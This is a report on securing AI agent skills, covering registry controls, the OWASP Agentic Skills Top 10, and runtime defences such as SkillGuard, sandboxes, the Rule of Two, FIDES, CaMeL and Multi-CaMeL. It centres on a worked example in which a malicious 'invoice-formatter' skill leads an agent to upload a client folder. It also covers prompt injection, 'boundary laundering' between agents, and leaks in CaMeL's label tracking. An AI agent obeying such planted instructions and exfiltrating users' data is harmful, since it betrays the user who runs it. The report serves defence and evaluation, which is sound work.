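The alarms are more useful for deciding which skills a person should read. If a review takes 15 minutes, one reviewer would need about 13 weeks to check the 2,136 flagged skills in the first column and about 12 years to read all 100,000. At 500 new skills a day, the detector would raise 11 to 18 alarms daily, which a small team could handle.

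A registry can also accept a lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms. Etteib and colleagues' totals suggest that their scan flagged only the 359 skills. If so, its false positive rate was at most 0.17%, even counting every disputed skill and attack tool as harmless. A scanner with that rate and the 52% detection rate from their laboratory test would catch 84 of 160 malicious skills and raise about 170 false alarms. A third of its alarms would be right, but it would miss nearly half the malicious skills.

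A registry could also run two different detectors. If SkillLite checked everything SkillDetonate had flagged, and the two made their mistakes independently, about 103 attacks and 96 false alarms would still be flagged. Their mistakes probably overlap, though, because all detectors tend to flag security tools and password managers. Etteib and colleagues' review gives some reason for optimism, since only 3 of the 133 skills flagged by both their detector and a model that read the full text were clear false alarms.

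### Checks on origin and change

A registry can also check who published a skill, whether anyone has altered it and what it is allowed to do. These checks don't depend on recognising an attack, but each has a gap.

| Control | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publishers | A stranger publishes a skill under a known company's name | A verified publisher turns out to be dishonest, or loses control of the account |
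| Signatures | Someone alters the files between the author and the user | The author signs a malicious skill |
| Pinning | A harmless skill turns malicious after installation | The skill is malicious from the start |
| Permission manifests | An invoice skill contacts a server it never declared | An email skill misuses the access it needs |
| Chains of vouching | An unknown author buys popularity with fake downloads | One person in the chain approves a skill carelessly |
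| Revocation | Installed copies stay in use after the registry removes a skill | The skill steals data before anyone discovers it |

**Verified publishers.** According to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. Publishing on ClawHub in early 2026 required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Antiy attributed the 1,184 malicious skills it identified to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Identity checks would make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name. They would also have stopped the fake "clawhub" tool from looking official. But they reveal little about a publisher's intentions, and a thief who takes over a verified account inherits its reputation.

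**Signatures.** An author signs a skill with a private key, and the agent software checks the signature before loading the files. If the instructions that agents fetch from Moltbook's site were signed, an intruder there would also need the author's key to change them. But Li and colleagues point out that a signature shows who wrote a skill, not what it will do. It also covers only the skill's own files, not the packages or web pages that the skill fetches later.

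**Pinning.** Pinning fixes a skill to the exact version that the user or a reviewer approved, whereas a signature lets the author issue new versions. If one character changes, the skill's hash no longer matches. Pinning would have protected anyone who installed a Paperclip clone while it was still harmless, but not the users of AIR's skill, because its files never changed.

Ox Security's figures for MCP servers suggest how often pinning comes too late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious from the first version Ox observed, so there was no clean version to pin. That is presumably 82% of the servers Ox judged malicious, not of all MCP servers. The share that were malicious from the beginning could be lower, because a server could have changed before Ox first looked at it. Pinning is also no help with the 67% that ran on the publisher's own machines, where the user has no files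 to pin. Skills do have files, but we can't infer from Ox's 82% how many malicious skills started out clean.

Pinning also delays security fixes for legitimate skills, breaks those that update themselves and requires the user to approve every new version. Li and colleagues suggest requesting approval only when an update changes the skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. That would be more convenient, but somebody would have to measure the change in behaviour, and one added sentence is enough to make a formatting skill steal data.

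In a **permission manifest**, a skill's author lists the files it will read, the tools it will use and the addresses it will contact, and the agent software enforces the list. If Marta's skill didn't declare the archive server, the upload would fail; if it did, a reviewer could ask why an invoice formatter needs one. The current standard has only the optional tool list, which some products ignore. Li and colleagues want the standard to specify what the software must do with such a declaration.

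A manifest would also help the other checks. SkillDetonate needs a list of approved addresses, and SkillLite has to infer which abilities a skill should have. But if users have to approve each item in the manifest, they will start approving everything. Li and colleagues note that this happened with early versions of Android's permission system.

In a **chain of vouching**, people sign statements that they have examined a particular version of a skill. A user who trusts Anna might accept a skill that Anna has checked, or one checked by Ben, for whom Anna vouches. Fake downloads don't help an attacker, because accounts without a trusted connection don't count. But errors accumulate along the chain. If each person in a chain of four is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

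Even careful reviewers can accept a malicious skill. Those who accepted AIR's skill into a GitHub collection could have read every line correctly and found nothing harmful, because the harmful instructions only appeared later.

Removing the Paperclip clones from skills.sh left the installed copies in place, because the standard defines no way to tell a user's agent that its copy is unsafe. Browser makers can disable a malicious extension on their users' computers. Agent software could do something similar by checking a signed list of withdrawn skills' hashes every time it loads a skill.

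Such a list would shorten an attack, but it couldn't recover stolen keys or remove instructions that the skill had written into AGENTS.md. An attacker could also publish a slightly altered copy of the skill with a new hash. And whoever controls the list could disable any skill on every machine that uses the list, so users would need some assurance about how the controller uses that power.

### The OWASP list

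Most of these controls also appear in guidance from OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the most serious risks in web applications. OWASP published version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on 17 August 2026, according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, a post by the security company Mend. Drafts had been public since at least March. The project includes working code for signing, sandboxing and pinning, so a registry doesn't have to build these from scratch.

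A March summary on a security blog, *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), gives the risks in this order:

1. Malicious skills
2. Supply chain compromise
3. Over-privileged skills
4. Insecure metadata, such as a misleading name or description
5. Unsafe deserialization, where merely loading a data file can run code hidden in it
6. Weak isolation
7. Update drift, where the installed version no longer matches the reviewed one
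8. Poor scanning
9. Lack of governance
10. Reuse across platforms

The ninth risk in a draft of OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* concerns organisations that don't know which skills their staff have installed. The draft recommends an inventory, audits and identity controls. The tenth risk arises when someone moves a skill to a product with different rules, and the draft recommends checking the skill again there. It rates both risks as medium.

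OWASP has separate lists for language models and for agents. SecureFlag's *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) explains that the skills list covers what skills do, how people distribute them and how attackers exploit them. The skills list overlaps considerably with the other two, since a malicious skill can involve prompt injection, which is on the language model list, and tool misuse, which is on the agent list.

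The list is useful for checking whether a registry or company has overlooked a whole class of problem. It doesn't show how much protection each measure gives, and following it is voluntary. "Poor scanning" fairly describes several results above, but even a registry with the best available scanner would miss attacks.

### Open publishing and curated registries

A curated registry lists a skill only after someone has approved it. The best argument for curation is that open registries may check very little. Ox Security submitted a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces as a test. Nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The test used a single server and covered MCP rather than skills, but it shows that review can stop an attack that most open sites let through. A curated registry also gives users someone to hold responsible, and it can require signatures,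 pinned dependencies and manifests before listing a skill.

But review has to keep up with the number of submissions. Reading 500 new skills a day at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, or about 16 full-time reviewers, not counting updates. Li and colleagues cite discouraging precedents from browser extensions, where studies found large numbers of malicious Chrome extensions and systematic weaknesses in human review at that scale. They also warn that calling skills "vetted" after only a scan overstates what the scan can support. Users may then be less careful than on an open site.

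Open publishing lets people share knowledge without asking permission. An accountant who can't program can write a useful skill in an afternoon, and might not bother if approval took a month. OpenAI's reviewed ChatGPT plugins never attracted many developers or users, although the programming they required was probably a bigger obstacle than the review. By confirmed counts, at least 98% of published skills are not malicious, so strict rules would mostly burden honest authors. Reviewers may also reject legitimate security tools, which Etteib and colleagues had trouble classifying even after reading them in full. Open sites also help researchers, since the large studies of malicious skills depended on downloading everything.

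Even if registries accepted only reviewed skills, people could still install unreviewed ones. A skill is just a folder, so anyone can copy one from GitHub, where no registry scans it.

A registry could let anyone publish, while agents by default install only reviewed, pinned versions and install anything else only if the user explicitly chooses it. Li and colleagues mention a registry that already catalogues, scans and signs skills as an additional channel alongside the open ones. Combining open publishing with reviewed defaults seems the most practical arrangement, because reviewers could start with the skills that people want to install. New authors would be at a disadvantage, since hardly anyone would see their work until a reviewer had time for it.

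## What limits the damage once an agent has read a malicious instruction?

Suppose the registry's checks missed "invoice-formatter", and Marta's agent has read the backup step and is about to obey it. Training makes agents less likely to obey such instructions, and scanning keeps some malicious skills off her laptop, but both sometimes fail. When both fail, her client folder stays private only if something other than the model stops the upload.

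A rule such as "never share client data" in the system prompt is only more text in the same context as the attacker's. In tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, such an instruction reduced disclosures but didn't end them. If the program that carries out the tool calls enforces the rule instead, nothing the model writes can change it. OpenAI advises companies to use authorisation and policy controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

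### Permissions for each skill

A permission system enforces a skill's manifest, the author's list of what the skill needs. It sits between the model and its tools and blocks any tool call that the manifest doesn't cover.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to skills. It denies any action that nobody has explicitly authorised. For sensitive actions it asks the user, who can approve once, approve for the rest of the session, or refuse. Before the agent runs a script, a small helper agent works out which permissions the script needs.

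SkillGuard lowered the success rate of SKILL-INJECT's attacks from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious injections and from 35.3% to 20.7% for contextual ones, so about half of the attacks that had worked before still worked. Its list of permissions covered 99.93% of the files, services and other objects that 1,260 real skills used, but some permissions were too broad. Pan and colleagues conclude that the riskiest ones need a list of allowed targets. For example, if Marta's skill is allowed to call outside services to look up tax rates, that permission could also cover the archive server. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average, and agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks in Codex, though not in Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

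A fixed list also can't take account of what the user has just asked for. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, give the example of a real skill called "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on Telegram, along with network settings and the history of commands typed on the computer. Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if

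sensitive action AND (the request doesn't authorise it OR the task succeeds without it)

Marta's backup step fails both tests, because she never asked for an upload and the agent can format the invoices without one. Wu and colleagues tested skills by generating suitable requests, removing one suspicious action at a time and checking whether the task still succeeded. They found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%). Many of the skills' authors had probably just been careless, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

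They then rewrote skills so that these actions were available only for requests that needed them. Agents carried out 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions, and all the legitimate tasks in the test still worked. However, SkillScope identifies suspect actions by comparing each action with the skill's declared purpose, which an attacker can word to cover the theft, as with SkillLite. The analysis could also miss instructions that a skill fetches later. Wu and colleagues leave behaviour that they can't observe to other controls, such as sandboxes and network filters.

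### Sandboxes, network rules and secret brokers

A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limit, so it applies to scripts as well as to commands the model writes. If Marta's sandbox contains only the June invoices, neither the backup step nor a hidden script can read the client folder. Either can still upload the invoices if the sandbox has a network connection.

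The drawback is that somebody has to choose the right files for each task, and a skill that needs anything else will fail. Li and colleagues also point out that the standard doesn't require a skill to state what it needs, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is restrictive enough.

Egress control uses a firewall or proxy outside the sandbox to limit which network addresses the agent may contact. Formatting invoices needs no network access, so Marta could block every address for this task. Most agents are harder to restrict. A research agent has to open pages nobody listed in advance, and an email agent has to contact the mail server, through which it can write to anybody.

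A list of permitted addresses also does little to control who receives the data. If the agent may contact GitHub, it can publish Marta's files there under the attacker's account. The list doesn't cover the user's own browser either, which is why the link in the 2025 PowerPoint demonstration could get around the sandbox.

A secret broker is a separate program that keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. Suppose Marta's agent has to fetch invoices from her online accounting service. It writes the request with a placeholder where the key belongs. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves the machine, but only if the request is going to the accounting service. Because a carelessly written script never receives the key, it can't print it, which prevents the most common leak that Chen and colleagues found in skills.

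The broker doesn't prevent misuse of the account. An agent that has read a malicious instruction could still ask the accounting service to change a client's bank details, and the broker would add the key to the request. The broker also doesn't protect ordinary files. Somebody has to set it up for each service, and it has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read the broker's memory or files.

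### Separate agents and the Rule of Two

Marta could also divide the work between two agents, one that looks up the tax rate on the web but can't open her files, and one that edits the invoices but never reads web pages. The program that connects them passes only a number from the first to the second, so an instruction planted on the tax page can at worst produce a wrong tax rate. If the first agent could send a written summary instead, the summary could include the planted instruction, and the second agent would read it.

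This arrangement requires extra model calls, and a developer has to decide beforehand what the agents may tell each other. It also doesn't stop the backup step in SKILL.md, because the agent that has to read the skill also has access to the client folder.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this kind of separation into a design rule. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

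- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also includes changes such as deleting files. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

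Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the customer's details (A and B), so a person confirms every booking and the agent may open only links returned by trusted sources. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms (A and C), so it runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent changes a company's internal systems (B and C), so it reads only material from known authors. An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. For instance, it can research on the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

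Marta's agent has all three properties as soon as she installs a stranger's skill, because the skill is untrustworthy input. She can install only skills that someone she trusts has reviewed, keep the client folder out of the agent's reach, or block the upload.

The rule is easy to apply, but two properties can be enough for some attacks. An agent that reads Moltbook (A) and posts there (C) but has no private data complies with the rule, yet it could still repost a self-copying instruction for other agents to read. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't cover, and recommends using it alongside other protections.

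### How much can approval do?

When an agent needs all three properties, the software usually pauses each risky tool call until the user approves it. This could stop the simplest version of the theft from Marta, but not an upload hidden in a script that she agrees to run.

Approval also depends on people continuing to read the requests. If Marta's agent asks 40 times a day, 250 days a year, and one of those 10,000 requests is malicious, she could approve everything without looking and be right 9,999 times. Costa, Köpf and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue" and leave users open to manipulation. Meta likewise says that a design that follows its rule can fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

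Some evidence suggests that people avoid approval requests. Users had switched off approval in about nine in ten of the Codex sessions that passed through Liu, Shou and colleagues' decoy proxies. These users may have been less careful than most, since they had chosen proxies that led to badly protected servers. The figure also doesn't measure how often users who keep approval on approve something harmful.

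Asking the user less often would help, provided the software can identify which requests deserve attention. That requires tracking where the data in each request came from and who is allowed to see it.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control gives every email, file and web page two labels. One records whether the item comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Software outside the model maintains the labels and checks them before each tool call.

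When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

trusted(x and y) = trusted(x) AND trusted(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Marta and her colleague Tom may read the client folder, while Marta and a bakery may read the bakery's June invoice. Only Marta may then read a text based on both. If the agent summarises the client folder, the summary keeps the folder's label, so only Marta and Tom may read it. The label still applies when the agent rewords a document, whereas data-loss monitoring fails because it looks for suspicious content and no longer has anything to match.

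Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if both the decision to take it and the details are based on trusted data. Data may go to a destination only if everyone there is allowed to read it:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The owner of the archive server isn't allowed to read Marta's client folder, so the second rule blocks the backup however convincing the instruction is. This rule alone doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can obtain. The first rule alone would still let a trusted request send out secrets, on the assumption that the user meant to.

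The main difficulty is that software can't easily tell which part of the context influenced an answer, so the cautious choice is to give the answer the strictest labels found anywhere in the context. After the agent reads one stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the agent can no longer carry out most useful actions.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. Suppose Marta asks her agent to look up the current tax rate, update the June invoices and save them. FIDES would work as follows:

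1. Marta's request enters the context with a trusted label.
2. The model asks for the tax page. The program fetches the page and labels it untrusted.
3. Because this label is stricter than that of the context, the program stores the page in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name.
4. The model asks a second, isolated model to find the tax rate in the variable. The isolated model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
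5. The model asks to update the invoices with the second variable. The program checks the labels against the rules, fills in the value and makes the change.

An injection on the tax page reaches only the isolated model, which can't send or delete anything but can return a wrong rate. Marta would have to decide whether to allow untrusted numbers in invoices, and a stricter rule could forbid them.

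When the main model needs information from a document to choose its next step, FIDES can restrict the isolated model to an answer such as yes or no. A developer may allow the main model to read this answer even though it comes from an untrusted source, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings, where attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

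| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, rules not enforced | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The rules stopped every attack even without FIDES's variables, but they also halved the number of tasks that the basic agent completed. The variables recovered some of that loss. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks, compared with 41.9% for the basic agent under the rules. FIDES still completed 34 percentage points fewer than an agent with no protection. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models date from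 2024, and current ones would probably make better use of the variables.

The counts of zero successful attacks depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labeled as trusted. A company would have to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use. The corrected counts also exclude attacks that only changed the wording of a message, without affecting the agent's actions or leaking private data, though a false sentence in a summary could still do harm.

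### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses two models, but makes the whole plan in advance. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, a planning model reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Marta, the program might fetch the tax page, extract the rate, update each invoice and save it. A separate interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools.

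The planning model never sees the tax page. To extract the rate, the program calls a quarantined model without tools, much as FIDES does. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and permitted readers, and passes these tags to anything the program calculates from that value. Before a tool call, small functions written by the developer check the tags and allow or block the call.

An injection on the tax page can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. It may still affect which planned steps the program takes. If the program includes "pay the bill if it is overdue", a false date could trigger the payment.

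*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original AgentDojo results, in which CaMeL was much more secure than labelling untrusted text, repeating the user's task after it, or removing unneeded tools. The drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest, but its size depends on which checks are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that policy checks halve the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

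Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never marks the note as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the note, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. Another gap is in the software that restarts CaMeL after a blocked attempt. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause many attempts could recover all of it.

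An injection that reaches only the quarantined model can't produce such a program. A malicious skill might cause the planning model to write one if that model reads the skill as a trusted instruction.

FIDES has a related gap. It tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues chose to accept this gap. Closing it completely would prevent the agent from taking most public actions after it has read anything private.

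Garby and colleagues built an alternative on a small programming language and used a proof checker to verify that its labels can't be lost in this way. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof covers the tracking of labels, but it can't guarantee that the developer has labelled the data correctly or that the rules forbid every harmful action.

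Other successors try to track the influence of untrusted data more closely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which traces untrusted data through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive tool call.

### Messages between protected agents

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. An attacker had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

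The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary containing that text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because the data loses its untrusted label as it passes between agents.

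They also prove that the problem arises in any group of such agents in which a tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask for the tool's result to be included in a request to another agent.

Multi-CaMeL divides each message into a trusted instruction and a set of variables. The instruction might be "send the summary to Julie", with the summary in a variable that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks any message whose instruction part contains text from a tool, and the variables keep their labels.

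Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing the tools among several agents. The table shows the attack success rate over 949 attempts per model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
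| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% in the middle column is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all using boundary laundering. An attacker who knew that the agents pass text to each other would probably do better, because the benchmark's attacks were written for single agents.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but only 0.85 for those two. Developers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any output.

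With GPT-5.5, a developer who accepted this drawback would see no measurable gain on the benchmark, because no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. There is still a case for using CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test with attackers who adapted, in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. It seems worth the drawback for an agent that handles payments or medical files, and less clearly so for one that sorts photographs.

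Multi-CaMeL also requires the sender and receiver to run the same software, so it suits a company's own agents. A post on Moltbook comes from a stranger's agent and has no reliable labels, so a protected agent would have to treat all of it as untrusted data.

### Is a skill an instruction or data?

Skills cause the same problem for CaMeL and FIDES as for the instruction hierarchy. If CaMeL's planning model reads SKILL.md as trusted, the backup step becomes part of the program. If the system treats the file as data, the agent doesn't format Marta's invoices.

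Similarly, many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES normally blocks these tasks on purpose, which is one reason it completed only about half of the banking tasks.

When the planner trusts a skill, the rule about readers matters most because it can still prevent the upload after the attacker has influenced the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all such rules in their tests, so the 0.0% for multi-CaMeL doesn't apply to Marta's case.

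Some researchers have started to build controls of this kind for skills. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes several. SIGIL translates a skill's prose into a program with fixed input and output types, and its developers tested it on public skills with three models. VIGIL enforces rules about the order of a skill's actions, their details and where data may go. The paper's own system, ClosureBound, checks at each action that the skill and everything it depends on are still the versions the user approved. Like pinning, this check doesn't help if the skill was malicious from the start. If SIGIL translated SKILL.md faithfully, the resulting program would also include the backup step.

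### The invoice theft under each control

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each skill | An upload by a skill that has no permission to use the network | An upload that the skill has declared as a backup, or that a broad network permission covers |
| Sandbox with only the June invoices | Any reading of the client folder, by the agent or a script | An upload of the June invoices, if the network is open |
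| Egress control | A direct upload to the archive server | The same files sent through Marta's email, or to the attacker's account on a permitted site |
| Secret broker | Theft of the key to her accounting service | Theft of files, and misuse of the accounting service through the broker |
| Human approval | An upload to an unfamiliar address, if Marta reads the request | An upload inside a "formatting script", or one she approves out of habit |
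| Separate agents | An instruction on the tax page | The backup step in SKILL.md, and a false tax rate |
| Information-flow control | Sending the client folder to anyone who isn't among its readers | An upload by a script that runs outside the label tracking, or data with the wrong label |

The script in the last row is a serious limitation. Garby and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers only what the software tracks. If the agent runs an ordinary script with full access to the laptop, the software tracks only a single tool call, and the script can read and send files without further checks. The developer therefore also has to run scripts in a sandbox, or block every script that could both read private files and use the network.

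For a task as narrow as Marta's, a sandbox that contains the June invoices and has no network connection would stop all three versions of the theft. She could type in the tax rate herself. Labels are more useful for an agent that has to combine private files, email and the web, because a complete block would keep it from doing its work.

### What people run in practice

OpenClaw offers a sandbox, but users have to switch it on. The Register found that this was still the case in version 2.0, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on 30 August 2026, and that the program stored passwords and keys unencrypted. Version 2.0 also lets several people share a session, but The Register reported that the controls for shared sessions did not restrict access to the network or the file system.

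OpenClaw's two defaults, no sandbox and unencrypted secrets, make each other worse. Without a sandbox, a malicious skill's script runs with the user's own access, and if it can open the stored secrets, it doesn't have to decrypt them. Encryption alone wouldn't fully solve this, because OpenClaw has to decrypt a key to use it, and a malicious program on the same machine might copy it then. A broker that runs separately from the agent would protect keys better. The easier installation probably also brings in users who won't look for the sandbox setting. Earlier in 2026, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the program was far too dangerous for people who can't use a command line.

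NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, runs agents in containers, which are isolated environments with their own view of the file system. VentureBeat described it as having a smaller attack surface and as more suitable for organisations that want a narrower security boundary. That assessment is based on NanoClaw's design, not on an attack test. A container protects only what is outside it, so if Marta gives the container her client folder and an open network connection, the backup step still works.

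In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of concerns including data leaks and unauthorised deletion. If staff comply, this removes the risk from those computers, but staff also lose the benefits of using the agent there. Private users and most private companies could continue to run it, and several local governments announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw at about the same time.
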